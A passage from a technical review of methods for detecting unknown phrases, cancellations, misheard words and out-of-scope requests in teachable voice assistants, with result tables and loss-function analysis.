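| Calibrated entropy + syntax | 48.53 | 57.97 | 49.60 |
| Calibrated entropy + syntax + vocabulary | 41.77 | 40.63 | 42.66 |

On the restaurant data, the full method raises F1 from 40.35 to 48.53. Plain confidence with calibrated concentrations reaches 48.40, so entropy adds only 0.13 points. It adds 1.75 points on Snips and 2.59 on ATIS. All these scores also count correctly labelled new names as found.

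Adding syntax to plain confidence gains 8.15 points on the restaurant data and about 0.2 on the others. The restaurant phrases are mostly noun phrases like "my mom's birthday", which form neat branches of a dependency tree. Many of the new names in ATIS are single words, and many in Snips are not noun phrases.

The vocabulary check worsens results on all three sets, because many words new to the tagger are not part of any name. Shen and colleagues also tried running the tagger repeatedly with random parts switched off and measuring how much its output varied. This takes several times the computation and scored 29.95 on the restaurant data, lower than plain confidence.

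### Distance from known slots

A distance-based detector uses the vector the network computes for each word instead of the label scores. Training words with the same label tend to have similar vectors, so each label has a cluster of vectors around a centre. A word whose vector is far from every centre is probably something new.

Wu and colleagues compared this distance detector with a softmax threshold on Snips and ATIS, with some slot types hidden from training. Both detectors use the same BERT-based network. The distance detector has two versions. The minimum rule flags a word if the distance to its nearest cluster exceeds a threshold. The difference rule flags a word if the difference between its distances to the farthest and nearest clusters is small, meaning that no cluster stands out as the right one.

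A made-up example in two dimensions shows how the rules can give different results. The clusters for O, ROOM and SETTING are centred at (0, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 4), and both thresholds are 2.

| Word's vector | Distance to O | Distance to ROOM | Distance to SETTING | Minimum rule | Difference rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 3.5) | 3.54 | 4.95 | 0.71 | 0.71, no flag | 4.24, no flag |
| (3, 3) | 4.24 | 3.16 | 3.16 | 3.16, flag | 1.08, flag |
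| (8, 0) | 8.00 | 4.00 | 8.94 | 4.00, flag | 4.94, no flag |

The word at (8, 0) is unlike any known room, but still much closer to the rooms than to anything else. The difference rule accepts it as a room, and a softmax threshold would probably do the same.

The best softmax detector combines a classifier for all the labels with one that only separates O from the rest, and flags a word when both have low confidence. The table compares it with the better of the two distance rules, which was the minimum rule on Snips and the difference rule on ATIS. Token F1 scores individual words.

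| Data | Types hidden | Softmax, span F1 | Softmax, token F1 | Distance, span F1 | Distance, token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snips | 5% | 23.58 | 37.55 | 31.67 | 46.97 |
| Snips | 15% | 24.70 | 45.32 | 32.19 | 53.75 |
| Snips | 30% | 30.66 | 52.10 | 38.64 | 55.24 |
| ATIS | 5% | 32.49 | 43.48 | 47.78 | 51.54 |
| ATIS | 15% | 41.23 | 43.13 | 50.92 | 52.24 |
| ATIS | 30% | 41.76 | 51.87 | 51.26 | 56.59 |

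Distance scores higher in every row. It also reduces accuracy on known slots less, with a span F1 for known types of 93.10 against 89.59 on Snips with 5% hidden. However, Wu and colleagues chose both detectors' thresholds to maximise the score on development requests in which the unknown phrases were already marked. A team without such requests would have to set the threshold some other way and should expect lower scores.

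In the largest group of the distance detector's errors (28%), it assigned unknown words to a known type with similar vocabulary or context. In "play kurt cobain ballad tunes", with artists hidden, it labelled "kurt cobain" a genre. Other errors split phrases. In "when will paris by night aired", it flagged "paris" and "night" but labelled "by" O. The dependency climb from the 2017 procedure might fix this error, since "by night" depends on "paris" in a correct parse.

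An assistant can also measure distance between whole requests. *User-in-the-loop Adaptive Intent Detection for Instructable Digital Assistant* (Lair, Delgrange and colleagues, 2020) presents AidMe, a system for assistants that start with no skills. AidMe compares each request with those it has stored and asks the user to explain if none is similar enough. This works for a wholly new kind of request, but it would probably miss the unknown phrase in "set the living room light to study mode", because that request differs by only a couple of words from "set the living room light to fifty percent".

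### Taggers since 2021

Later taggers build uncertainty into training. *E-NER* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2023) replaces softmax with a function that outputs non-negative evidence for each label, then adds 1 to get the concentrations. Uncertainty is the number of labels divided by the sum of the concentrations. For concentrations of 20, 1 and 1 it is 3/22, or 14%, and for 1, 1 and 1 it is 100%. Concentrations can no longer drop below 1, so the false certainty at −13 cannot arise. Because the training data has no unfamiliar words, the tagger uses the words it gets wrong as substitutes, and an extra term in the loss raises its uncertainty on them.

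AUC is the chance that a detector ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing scores 0.5. For names absent from training, ranking by an ordinary BERT tagger's confidence gave an AUC of 0.689, and ranking by uncertainty gave 0.751. The full training method raised the uncertainty score only to 0.760. It helped more on text from an unfamiliar domain, raising AUC from 0.756 to 0.799.

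The words around a word can also make a model less certain about it. In *Uncertainty Estimation on Sequential Labeling via Uncertainty Transmission*, He, Yu and colleagues (2023) pass evidence between the words of a sentence before scoring each one. On a set of restaurant requests with some slot types hidden, their method scored an AUC of 75.1% for recognising the hidden types, compared with 64.3% for running a model repeatedly with random parts switched off. Their method did worse at recognising phrases with wrong boundaries, scoring 65.6% against 72.3%. A score that finds unfamiliar phrases well may therefore be a poor guide to where they start and end.

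*Novel Slot Detection with an Incremental Setting* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes a network that directly predicts phrases, each with a start, an end and a type. A phrase with a definite start and end but the type O counts as unknown. On Snips, the span F1 was 39.49 with 5% of types hidden and 40.72 with 15% hidden, both about eight points above the distance detector. On ATIS with 15% hidden, it was 61.71, against 50.92 for the distance detector.

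The new method's lead over the distance detector is uncertain on ATIS with 5% hidden. Liang and colleagues report 39.20 for their method and 10.27 for the distance detector, but Wu and colleagues had reported 47.78 for the same detector. Different hidden types could explain such a large difference.

### Signals inside language models

Distance methods need a reference cluster, and a language model's training text is enormous and usually not public. *Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models* (2025) builds the reference from the vectors of tokens (words or pieces of words) in high-quality answers. The distance is the Mahalanobis distance, which allows for a cluster being wider in some directions than in others:

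d = √((v − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (v − μ))

Here v is the token's vector, μ is the cluster's centre, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes the cluster's spread. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) describes a relative version that subtracts the distance to general text, so that a word that is rare everywhere is not mistaken for one that is new to this task. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) measures distances to two clusters, one from correct predictions and one from incorrect ones, and uses both distances to adjust the model's confidence.

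These token-level methods score the text the model generates. In the lamp example, they score the "50" in the command, after the model has already guessed. Other researchers look for a signal in the user's words. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used a tool that separates a model's internal vectors into many features, and found one that is active on the last token of names the model cannot recall facts about. In Google's Gemma 2 2B model, this feature responds to "Turquoise Submarine" as a Beatles song, while an opposite feature responds to "Yellow Submarine". This is promising for "study mode", because "Turquoise Submarine" is also a new combination of familiar words. Strengthening the unknown-name feature made the model decline almost every question about unknown names, and even one about a well-known basketball player.

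A model can contain such a signal without acting on it. In *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, Brzezinka (2026) trained a simple classifier on the internal vector at the end of each question. It separated real from invented Polish names in all twelve models, which came from four families. Of the models he examined, only Gemma-4-12B declined to answer of its own accord. Changing its familiarity signal reduced refusals about unknown names from 73% to zero and raised refusals about well-known names from 24% to 100%. Qwen3-14B gave confident false answers instead. A developer with access to a model's internal vectors could use a similar classifier to trigger a question to the user, but the classifier covers the whole request and would not identify the unfamiliar phrase.

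Familiarity is also the wrong test for some private phrases. If a model has read about study modes on other lamps, "study mode" will seem familiar whatever this user means by it. In *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026), a similar signal separated well-known names from invented ones almost perfectly, but was much worse at predicting whether the answer would be correct.

### How each signal fails in use

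| Signal | In its favour | How its failure shows |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | Every tagger already computes it | The tagger labels the phrase O with 95% probability, and the lamp comes on at full brightness |
| Vocabulary | It had the highest word recall of any single signal in 2017 | The assistant asks about harmless new words, such as "kindly", and misses phrases made of common ones |
| Syntax | It turns "brother's" into a phrase the user can define | A parsing error produces a question that is too long or covers the wrong words |
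| Dirichlet entropy | It uses information that softmax discards, and its threshold needs no unknown phrases | After retraining, the same threshold may flag far more or far fewer words |
| Distance | It beat softmax in every comparison on hidden slot types | The assistant treats the phrase as a similar known type, such as an artist as a genre |

Some of these failures produce strange questions, which a team can find by reading its logs for questions that users ignored or dismissed. The others produce no question, so people have to find them by checking a sample of the requests that the assistant carried out without asking.

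For a first release, calibrated confidence with the dependency climb is a sensible choice. It comes within two or three points of the best entropy score on all three datasets that Shen and colleagues used, and is easier to interpret. The vocabulary check is worth including only if missed phrases do much more harm than unnecessary questions.

Any of these detectors may be a temporary measure. When Jia and colleagues added just 178 personalised requests to the tagger's training data, the naive baseline outperformed their full procedure.

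## Training one model to label slots and find phrase boundaries

Those 178 requests helped because the tagger could learn from them what private phrases look like. Ping and colleagues at Amazon likewise replaced hand-written rules with training. Their concept parser, the program that finds unknown phrases for Alexa's teaching feature, learns from the same requests both to label slots and to divide the sentence into meaningful phrases. The second task is meant to help with unknown phrases that a slot tagger would miss.

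### Two heads on one encoder

Their example is "show me navigation to where we go camping every year". The last six words name a place, but they look nothing like "downtown" or "near the station". Words such as "we", "go" and "every" are labelled O almost everywhere else, so a slot tagger may well label the whole phrase O. The dependency climb from 2017 would also miss the full phrase. It does not follow the link from "year" to the verb, so if it started from "year", it would stop at "every year" and ask the user about that.

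Dividing the sentence into chunks is easier: [show] [me] [navigation] [to] [where we go camping every year]. A program can do this without knowing that the last chunk is a location. Ping and colleagues present this division as the output a chunking model should produce, not as output recorded from one. The table marks the chunks with B and I labels.

| Word | Correct slot label | Slot label if the tagger passes over the phrase | Chunk label |
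|---|---|---|---|
| show | O | O | B |
| me | O | O | B |
| navigation | O | O | B |
| to | O | O | B |
| where | B-LOCATION | O | B |
| we | I-LOCATION | O | I |
| go | I-LOCATION | O | I |
| camping | I-LOCATION | O | I |
| every | I-LOCATION | O | I |
| year | I-LOCATION | O | I |

BERT turns the request into one vector per token, and two small networks called heads take these vectors as input. Each head has a hidden layer of 300 units and a softmax. The slot head outputs probabilities for the slot labels, and the chunk head outputs probabilities for the chunk labels. The heads have separate parameters, but training also adjusts BERT using the errors of both, so its vectors contain information about phrase boundaries as well as slot types. A third head scores whether a request is worth asking the user about, but the public-data experiment did not use it.

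### Where the chunk labels come from

Ping and colleagues generated the chunk labels with existing software instead of paying people to mark them. They used two programs from the AllenNLP library, one for semantic role labelling and one for constituency parsing.

Semantic role labelling works out who did what to whom. For each verb, the program marks the phrases that refer to participants in the event and names each phrase's role. In the camping request, the verb "show" has a recipient, "me", and a thing shown, "navigation to where we go camping every year". The verb "go" has its own roles, including "we" as the people who go.

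Constituency parsing divides a sentence into phrases nested inside one another. Unlike the dependency tree in the 2017 procedure, a constituency tree contains whole phrases. For the camping request these include:

- navigation to where we go camping every year
- to where we go camping every year
- where we go camping every year
- we go camping every year
- every year

The two analyses are closely related. *Syntactic Scaffolds for Semantic Structures* (Swayamdipta, Thomson and colleagues, 2018) explains that the annotators of PropBank, a widely used collection of text with role labels, marked roles on top of constituents. In the larger collection used in the paper, 44% of the phrases with roles were noun phrases, 13% were prepositional phrases, and the rest were of other kinds, so a method that looks only for noun phrases would miss more than half of them.

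Neither program alone gives the chunks in the example. The roles of "show" produce a chunk that is too long because it includes "navigation to". The constituency tree contains the right phrase, but also longer and shorter ones. Ping and colleagues used a "fusion" of the two outputs but did not explain how they combined them.

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2022) faced the same problem in *Unsupervised Slot Schema Induction for Task-oriented Dialog*, where they extracted possible slot values from unlabelled conversations. They note that there is no standard rule for which constituents to extract or which level of the tree to take them from. One method they tested takes the smallest phrases longer than one word. It would pick "every year" from the camping request.

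### The losses

Each head has a cross-entropy loss, which is the −log p(correct label) of ordinary tagger training, summed over the request and scaled:

L_slot = −(1 / (L × N₁)) Σᵢ Σⱼ yᵢⱼ log ŷᵢⱼ

L_chunk = −(1 / (L × N₂)) Σᵢ Σⱼ cᵢⱼ log ĉᵢⱼ

- L is the number of tokens in the request, i is a token and j is a label.
- N₁ is the number of slot labels and N₂ the number of chunk labels.
- yᵢⱼ is 1 if j is the correct slot label for token i, and 0 otherwise. cᵢⱼ is the same for chunk labels.
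- ŷᵢⱼ is the slot head's probability for label j at token i, and ĉᵢⱼ is the chunk head's.

Suppose the slot head assigns 25% probability to the correct slot label for "camping", and the chunk head assigns 90% to the correct chunk label. Before scaling, the word adds −log 0.25 = 1.39 to the slot loss and −log 0.90 = 0.11 to the chunk loss.

The restaurant data have five slot types and therefore 11 slot labels. If the only chunk labels are B and I, the scaling makes an equally bad error count 5.5 times as much in the chunk loss as in the slot loss. Ping and colleagues describe the slot loss as an average across tokens, which would mean dividing by L alone, so a developer should check which version a library computes.

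A third term pulls the two heads towards agreement. It is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and positive otherwise:

L_KL = (1 / (L × N)) Σᵢ Σⱼ ĉᵢⱼ log(ĉᵢⱼ / ŷᵢⱼ)

Here j runs over N labels that both heads share. The total loss is a weighted sum:

L_total = α₁ L_slot + α₂ L_chunk + α₃ L_KL + (1 − α₁ − α₂ − α₃) L_rel

L_rel is the loss of the relevance head, and the developer chooses the weights α₁, α₂ and α₃.

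The KL formula above omits the minus sign in front of the published one. Ping and colleagues don't define N or ẑ, the symbol they use for the probabilities. More importantly, they give no rule for matching the two heads' labels, which come from different sets. One head chooses among labels like B-LOCATION and O, and the other chooses among chunk labels.

### A word on which the heads disagree

One way to match the labels is to reduce each head's output to the probability that a word continues the same phrase as the word before it. This is the sum of the probabilities of all the I labels for the slot head, and the probability of the single I label for the chunk head.

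Suppose that during training the slot head gives "camping" 75% for O and 25% for I-LOCATION, while the chunk head gives it 90% for I and 10% for B. The divergence for this word is:

0.90 × log(0.90 / 0.25) + 0.10 × log(0.10 / 0.75) = 1.15 − 0.20 = 0.95

If the chunk head stays at 90%, the divergence changes with the slot head as follows.

| Slot head's probability of "yes" | Divergence | With the published minus sign |
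|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.38 | −2.38 |
| 25% | 0.95 | −0.95 |
| 60% | 0.23 | −0.23 |
| 90% | 0 | 0 |

Training lowers the loss, so the KL term raises the slot head's score for I-LOCATION in proportion to 0.90 − 0.25 = 0.65. It also lowers the chunk head's score for I in proportion to about 0.30. This second change moves the more accurate head towards the less accurate one, unless the developer blocks that part of the update. With the minus sign, the worst disagreement has the lowest value in the table, so training would push the heads apart. The sign is probably a misprint, since the system improved with this term in its loss.

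The matching rule matters most for words outside any slot. "Show" is a chunk of its own but is outside any slot, so its chunk label is B and its slot label is O. Under the yes-or-no rule, the heads agree because neither labels "show" as continuing a phrase. If a developer matched B with B instead, the KL term would push "show", "me", "navigation" and "to" towards starting a slot. The yes-or-no rule can also push words towards the wrong label. In "book a table", the words "a table" form a chunk but not a slot, so the KL term pushes "table" towards an I label and the slot loss has to counteract it.

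The KL term only affects training. When a user makes a request, the chunk head doesn't correct the slot head, which labels the camping phrase using what it and BERT have learned. A developer could also use the chunk head's output directly, for instance by flagging a whole chunk when any word in it is flagged.

### Results on the restaurant data

Ping and colleagues trained the parser for 20 passes through the restaurant data and tested it on the 416 personalised requests that Jia and colleagues had collected. The first row below shows the best 2017 procedure by phrase score, which used confidence and syntax. The last column, calculated from precision and recall, shows how many wrong phrases each system would mark for every 100 unknown phrases in the test.

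| System | Private phrases in training | Precision | Recall | F1 | Wrong marks per 100 unknown phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 procedure | no | 41.1 | 39.6 | 40.3 | 57 |
| BERT, slot head only | no | 44.0 | 55.1 | 48.9 | 70 |
| BERT, slot and chunk heads | no | 50.5 | 61.3 | 55.3 | 60 |
| BERT, slot head only | yes | 62.2 | 80.0 | 70.0 | 49 |
| BERT, slot and chunk heads | yes | 69.1 | 86.0 | 76.6 | 38 |

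With the slot head alone, BERT finds many more phrases than the 2017 procedure but also marks more wrong ones. Adding the chunk head helps it find more phrases and mark fewer wrong ones. Even the best system marks 38 wrong phrases per 100 unknown ones, although some of these differ from the correct phrase only by a preposition.

The chunk head raises F1 by 6.4 points when the training data has no private phrases and by 6.6 points when it does. Adding private phrases to the training data raises F1 by more than three times as much, 21.1 points with one head and 21.3 with two. Each change helps about as much with the other as without it, so a team has reason to make both. The chunk head takes less work because existing software produces its labels, and it can be in place before the first user says a private phrase such as "study mode".

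The figure for training examples is probably too favourable. Ping and colleagues don't say how many personalised requests they added, but any that came from the public development set share many phrases with the test set.

That objection doesn't apply to the 6.4-point gain, since neither system had seen a private phrase in training, but the gain is uncertain for other reasons. Ping and colleagues chose the loss weights "empirically" without saying on which data. If they used personalised requests, the test was not fully zero-shot. They also report only one result for each system, and with roughly 450 unknown phrases in the test, recall has a standard error of about 2.3 points. The chunk head probably helps, since it did in both settings, but its effect could be a few points larger or smaller.

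The experiment also does not show which part of the design produced the gain, because the two-head system adds both the chunk loss and the KL term, and the paper has no test of the chunk loss alone.

### What a reimplementer must decide

The reported weights are 0.5 for the slot loss, 0.5 for the chunk loss and 2.0 for the KL term. They add up to 3, so the formula for the total loss would give the relevance head a weight of −2 and reward its mistakes. This experiment had no relevance head, so the three weights should have added up to 1. Ping and colleagues most likely used them as plain multipliers. Dividing each by 3 gives 1/6, 1/6 and 2/3, which fits the formula and keeps the proportions. Either way, the KL term has four times the weight of each other loss, although it is the least clearly specified part of the system.

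Anyone rebuilding the system also needs a way to tell an unknown phrase from an ordinary slot value. The slot head should label both "downtown" and "where we go camping every year" as locations, but the assistant needs to ask the user only about the second. In Amazon's full system, the teaching component starts when Alexa fails to interpret or carry out a request, so a failed lookup could indicate that a phrase is unknown. Another option is to add a label for unknown phrases, but a tagger can't learn that label without examples.

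It makes sense to build the parser in stages, starting with the slot head alone, which should score about 48.9 on the public test. The developer can then add the chunk loss, and add the KL term only if it improves the score further. Stopping after the chunk loss avoids the problem of matching labels.

Earlier work supports the simpler version. *Frame-Semantic Parsing with Softmax-Margin Segmental RNNs and a Syntactic Scaffold* (2017) describes a role labeller that also learns to judge whether a stretch of words is a constituent. The extra task has a weight below 1, and the developers remove it after training. Swayamdipta and colleagues extended the method in 2018. The two tasks in their version share vectors, but no term compares their outputs, so the label sets can be unrelated. Their models beat earlier systems by 3.6 F1 points on one role-labelling collection and by 1.1 on PropBank, though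 part of that margin came from a stronger basic model.

Those systems learned constituents from trees that human annotators had checked. Ping and colleagues relied on a parser's predictions, which are less reliable on text unlike the parser's training data. Yu and colleagues avoid this problem by extracting phrases without labelled trees. They use a language model trained on conversations and look at its attention, which is how much weight the model gives to every other word when it processes each word. They merge neighbouring words with similar attention patterns if a second model, which learns tree structures from unlabelled text, also groups those words together. In a request for a restaurant serving modern global cuisine, this yields "a restaurant" and "modern global cuisine". A team with plenty of logged requests could use such phrases as chunk labels.

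### Does learning boundaries help with slots?

Zhou, Frohmann and colleagues (2026), in *Better Boundary Prediction Does Not Guarantee Better Structural Representation*, provide evidence against the general idea that learning to find phrase boundaries helps a model with other language tasks. They trained BERT and two other language models to restore missing punctuation and capital letters, on the theory that punctuation shows where phrases begin and end. BERT's F1 on that task rose from 79 to 89. The researchers then trained each model on 17 other language tasks, with and without the punctuation training beforehand. Only 9 of the 51 combinations of model and task improved, two of them significantly. Semantic role labelling got slightly worse in all three models.

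Punctuation is a much cruder guide to phrases than chunk labels, and these models learned it from financial news before training on the other tasks. On the restaurant data, Ping and colleagues trained both heads together on the same requests. For Amazon's internal data, they trained on chunks first and then on slots and relevance, and the two-head system had a lower F1 than the system without chunking. The order of training may matter, although the two experiments also differed in other ways.

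A simpler extra task, separating O from the other labels, also improved the best softmax detector of Wu and colleagues. With 15% of slot types hidden, adding a classifier for this task raised span F1 by 3.73 points on Snips and 1.35 on ATIS. Exact boundaries remained hard to find. The models could barely tell the first word of an unknown phrase from the later ones, so the researchers gave all of these words the same label.

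Another design finds the phrase in a separate step. The model in *Adaptive End-to-End Metric Learning for Zero-Shot Cross-Domain Slot Filling* (2023) has one module that marks where slot values start and end, ignoring their types. A second module then compares each marked phrase with the available types and picks the closest. The modules train together and need no shared labels, because the second works on phrases the first has marked. A teachable assistant with this design could mark "where we go camping every year" as a phrase before identifying it as a location.

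Slot filling has since moved towards language models that generate their answers. Hacioglu, K E and Stolcke (2025), in *SpeechLLMs for Large-scale Contextualized Zero-shot Slot Filling*, use models that take speech as input and can fill slots whose names were absent from training. Taggers can still have an advantage when exact boundaries matter. *SCOPE* (2026) compares a language-model system with several taggers on air traffic control messages. The language model recognised intents best, with 95.22% accuracy, but its slot F1 was 91.42, against 93.19 for the best tagger. The researchers attribute the difference to the taggers labelling each word separately, which suits precise boundaries. The language model was not trained specifically for slots, so the gap of less than two points may be easy to close.

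## Requests that should not lead to a teaching question

Even a good phrase detector can lead the assistant to ask a question it shouldn't. In "set the lights to, never mind", the last two words appear where a setting belongs and match no setting the assistant knows, just as "study mode" does. But the user has withdrawn the request, so there is nothing to teach. Ping and colleagues class such requests as "not teachable" and want the assistant to block the question. Other requests break off too early, contain misheard words, ask for something the device can't do, or fall outside the assistant's domain. Some contain nothing the assistant needs to learn, and some speech isn't meant for the assistant. The assistant has to tell these cases apart because the right reply differs.

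### Cancelled requests

People also hesitate and correct themselves, and neither should stop the assistant from carrying out a request. *Artificial Disfluency Detection, Uh No, Disfluency Generation for the Masses* (2022) describes a standard scheme for marking such speech. The words the speaker takes back are the reparandum, the words that replace them are the repair, and a cue such as "I mean" may come between them.

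| Kind | Utterance | Taken back | Cue | Repair | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hesitation | set the lights to, um, study mode | nothing | um | none | set the lights to study mode |
| Self-correction | set the lights to red, no, study mode | red | no | study mode | set the lights to study mode |
| Cancellation | set the lights to, never mind | set the lights to | never mind | none | nothing |

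If the user cancels a request, the assistant should not ask a teaching question, because it has nothing left to carry out. If the user only hesitates or corrects themselves, the request still contains "study mode", so a teaching question may be appropriate.

A program cleans up a self-correction by marking and deleting the reparandum (the words being replaced) and the cue. In "to Boston, I mean, to Denver", these are "to Boston" and "I mean". *Processing Self Corrections in a speech to speech system* describes a method that finds the reparandum by its resemblance to the repair, here "to Denver". *Strongly Incremental Repair Detection* (2014) gives 0.841 as the best F-score at the time for finding reparandum words in Switchboard, a collection of telephone conversations.

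That figure probably overstates how well such a program would recognise cancellations. A cancellation has no repair to compare with the withdrawn words, and the user takes back the whole request, whereas a reparandum is usually two or three words long. The best evidence of a cancellation is a cue such as "never mind", "forget it" or "cancel that". Many detectors ignore these cues, so a developer should add a separate check for them. The check also has to consider whether the phrase fills a slot in the request, because "Nevermind" in "play Nevermind" is the title of a Nirvana album. Amazon Science reports that Alexa's gap detector learned to reject "set the lights to, umm, never mind", but gives no success rate.

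When a user cancels a request, the assistant should drop it and say "OK". If it has already changed something, such as a lamp, it also has to change it back. *Richard* (2026), which describes a voice assistant for long-running tasks, treats changes already made separately from cancelling. That assistant also has separate commands for ending the conversation, muting notifications and cancelling the task, because "stop" could mean any of them.

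An assistant that fails to notice when a user cancels a request may keep asking questions. In an example from *Converse* (2022), a customer-service bot asks for an email address, and the user replies, "I don't want to check order status anymore". The bot apologises for not recognising the email address and asks for a zip code.

Assistants that act while the user is still speaking can also miss a correction. *Full-Duplex-Bench-v3* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested six voice systems on 100 recordings of people making requests in natural, halting speech. In one recording, the speaker changed a flight's destination from Rome to Milan, but Gemini Live 3.1 had called its flight tool with "Rome" 2.27 seconds before the speaker finished. On recordings with self-corrections, GPT-Realtime did best, completing 58.8% of the tasks. A conventional pipeline, which transcribes the speech before passing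 it to a language model, completed 17.6%. There were only about 20 such recordings, so each one moves a score by five or six points. An assistant should at least wait until the user finishes speaking before deciding that a phrase needs explaining.

### Cut-off speech

A user who says "set the living room light to" and then falls silent may be thinking, or the microphone may have cut out. The assistant can tell that the request is unfinished because the action is missing a required value and the last word, "to", needs something after it. It should wait a moment, then ask an ordinary clarification question, such as "What should I set it to?" If the user answers with a term the assistant doesn't understand, such as "study mode", it can then ask a teaching question.

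If the assistant asks before the user has finished speaking, it can mistake part of a phrase for the whole. Suppose the user pauses in the middle of "study mode" and the assistant asks what "study" means. If the user answers "50% brightness", the assistant stores that as the meaning of "study", which is also the name of a room.

Current systems often misjudge pauses. In the tests by Lin and colleagues, GPT-Realtime began speaking before the user had finished 13.5% of the time. Ultravox, a model with downloadable weights, did so 47.9% of the time. No system completed more than 55.6% of the tasks in which the speaker paused mid-sentence.

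One remedy is to do only harmless things early. *SayWhen* (2026) describes a customer who says, "Hi, I need to exchange a digital camera I bought." After the first five words, the system waited 0.4 seconds and gave a stock acknowledgement, 1.6 seconds before the customer finished. In other conversations, it looked up private records only after hearing a complete order number. A teachable assistant could similarly look up "study" during the pause but hold back its question.

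### Misheard words

If the assistant mishears "study mode" and asks what "steady mode" means, the user may not notice the error and may answer that it means 50% brightness. The assistant then stores that definition under "steady mode", and the next time it hears "study mode" correctly, it finds no definition.

Low confidence in a word suggests that the recogniser got it wrong, but the best question depends on the cause. In *Proactive for Uncertainty*, Peng, Ma and colleagues (2026) distinguish perception errors, caused by noise or lost sound, from comprehension errors, where the sound is clear but the recogniser struggles with a rare name, a technical term or an accent. Repeating the word helps with a perception error, but for a comprehension error it is better to ask the user to spell or clarify it. "Study mode" normally causes neither error, since the recogniser can transcribe it correctly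 and the assistant just doesn't know what it means.

The detectors use the recogniser's internal vectors. In clear recordings of financial calls, they found 58.0% of the wrong words, compared with 23.7% for a method based on the recogniser's output probabilities. Both methods wrongly flagged about 4% of the correct words. On accented speech, the detectors found 39.4% of the wrong words, compared with 13.3% for the other method. When a word shows signs of both a recognition error and a comprehension error, the system treats it as a comprehension error, because repeating the word would not help.

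On clean, read speech, asking the user questions was no better than having a language model correct the transcript without asking. In noisy financial speech, three rounds of questions lowered the share of wrong words from 17.6% to 12.1%. A language model with a synthetic voice played the user, so real conversations may go less well.

The question should cover only the doubtful words. In *Towards Natural Clarification Questions in Dialogue Systems*, Stoyanchev, Liu and Hirschberg wrote rules for a program to generate such questions and tested them on 84 sentences that each had one misrecognised word. The most used rule repeats everything before the doubtful word and adds "what?", which for the lamp gives "Set the living room light to what?" Raters scored how well the questions clarified the missing part on a five-point scale, and gave the program's questions 3.86 and questions written by people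 3.59. They only mildly preferred the program's questions to a request to repeat the whole sentence (3.37).

Some speech recognition errors would remain even if the user repeated the words. *Ask, Don't Guess* (Parashar, Jyothi and Sarawagi, 2026) trains a detector to predict whether hearing the words again would help. Its training labels come from differences in the recogniser's output on distant and close-up recordings of the same speech. If the recogniser confuses two similar-sounding words in both recordings, the detector learns not to ask for a repetition. In recorded meetings, the system removed 23% of word errors when a synthetic voice supplied the repetitions, and 16% when they came from the close-up recordings. However, it interrupted roughly five times a minute, which few people would tolerate.

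A question about the wrong kind of error confuses people. In *Detecting Inappropriate Clarification Requests in Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Liu, Sloan and colleagues, 2014), 17 people responded to suitable and unsuitable questions. One speaker was asked to spell "dole out punishment" as if it were a name, and objected that it was a phrase. A program used the replies and the type of question to classify questions as suitable or unsuitable with 88.5% accuracy, compared with 63.2% for always guessing "unsuitable".

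An assistant could run a similar check on the answer to a teaching question before storing anything. The check would miss some cases, because people sometimes ignore a bad question and repeat themselves. For example, one speaker who was asked for another word for "perbaric" said "Hyperbaric chamber".

A system can often recover the meaning of words it doesn't understand by asking the user the right questions. In *Can You Give Me Another Word for Hyperbaric?*, Ayan, Mandal and colleagues (2013) built a speech translator that asks users to spell unknown names, replace other unknown words, and choose between words that sound alike. It recovered the meaning of the problem words in 88 of 121 test sentences.

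### Actions the device cannot carry out

"Set the light to fifty degrees" contains no unknown words, and the software can interpret "fifty degrees" as a number and a unit, but the lamp has no setting in degrees. To detect this mismatch, the assistant needs a list of each device's actions and permitted values. The table shows how such a list applies to a lamp whose brightness runs from 0 to 100%.

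| Requested setting | Interpretation | Does the lamp allow it? | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| fifty percent | brightness, 50% | yes | carry it out |
| two hundred percent | brightness, 200% | no, the maximum is 100% | state the limit |
| fifty degrees | 50 degrees | no, it has no setting in degrees | "Did you mean 50 percent?" |
| study mode | none | can't tell yet | consider a teaching question |

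The assistant responds to "fifty degrees" with a confirmation question because, as Ping and colleagues point out, the request may result from a slip by the user or a recognition error. A developer could program the assistant to ask for confirmation whenever changing one word would produce a permitted request. If the user says no, or no such change exists, the assistant should say what the lamp can do. Asking for confirmation is fairly safe because the user can answer in one word. Liu and colleagues treated such questions as always suitable.

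A teaching question would be worse in either case. A user who meant "percent" would say so, and the assistant might store "fifty degrees" as another name for 50% brightness. If it later applied that definition to a thermostat, it would fail on an ordinary request. If the user really wanted something the lamp can't do, they would explain the request and the lamp still couldn't carry it out. Ping and colleagues report no separate results for this case, so it is unclear how well their system recognised it.

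### Requests outside the assistant's field

Someone might ask "how are my sports teams doing" when the assistant has no sports feature. "My sports teams" looks like a private phrase that the user could easily explain, but the assistant would still have no scores to report. It should say that it can't help with sports. To do so, it has to detect that the request fits none of its intents, a task researchers call out-of-scope detection.

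The sports question comes from CLINC150, a dataset introduced in *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction* (Larson, Mahendran and colleagues, 2019). It contains 22,500 requests covering 150 intents in ten fields such as banking, travel and the home, plus 1,200 out-of-scope requests. The test set has 4,500 in-scope requests and 1,000 out-of-scope ones. Crowd workers wrote both kinds in the same style, so a classifier can't rely on differences in wording to tell them apart. Out-of-scope requests were hard to collect, and about 31% of the requests written to be out of scope turned out to be in scope.

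Larson and colleagues compared three methods:

- Add "out of scope" as a 151st intent and train on examples of it.
- Reject a request if the probability of its top intent is below a threshold.
- Use one classifier to decide whether the request is in scope and a second to choose the intent.

The table shows their results for BERT alongside results for RoBERTa and Claude Haiku 4.5, which Rodrigues and Vas (2026) tested on the same data in *When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?*. RoBERTa is a variant of BERT. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model from Anthropic, received the list of intents and was allowed to answer "out of scope".

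| System | Out-of-scope training examples | Accuracy on supported requests | Out-of-scope recall |
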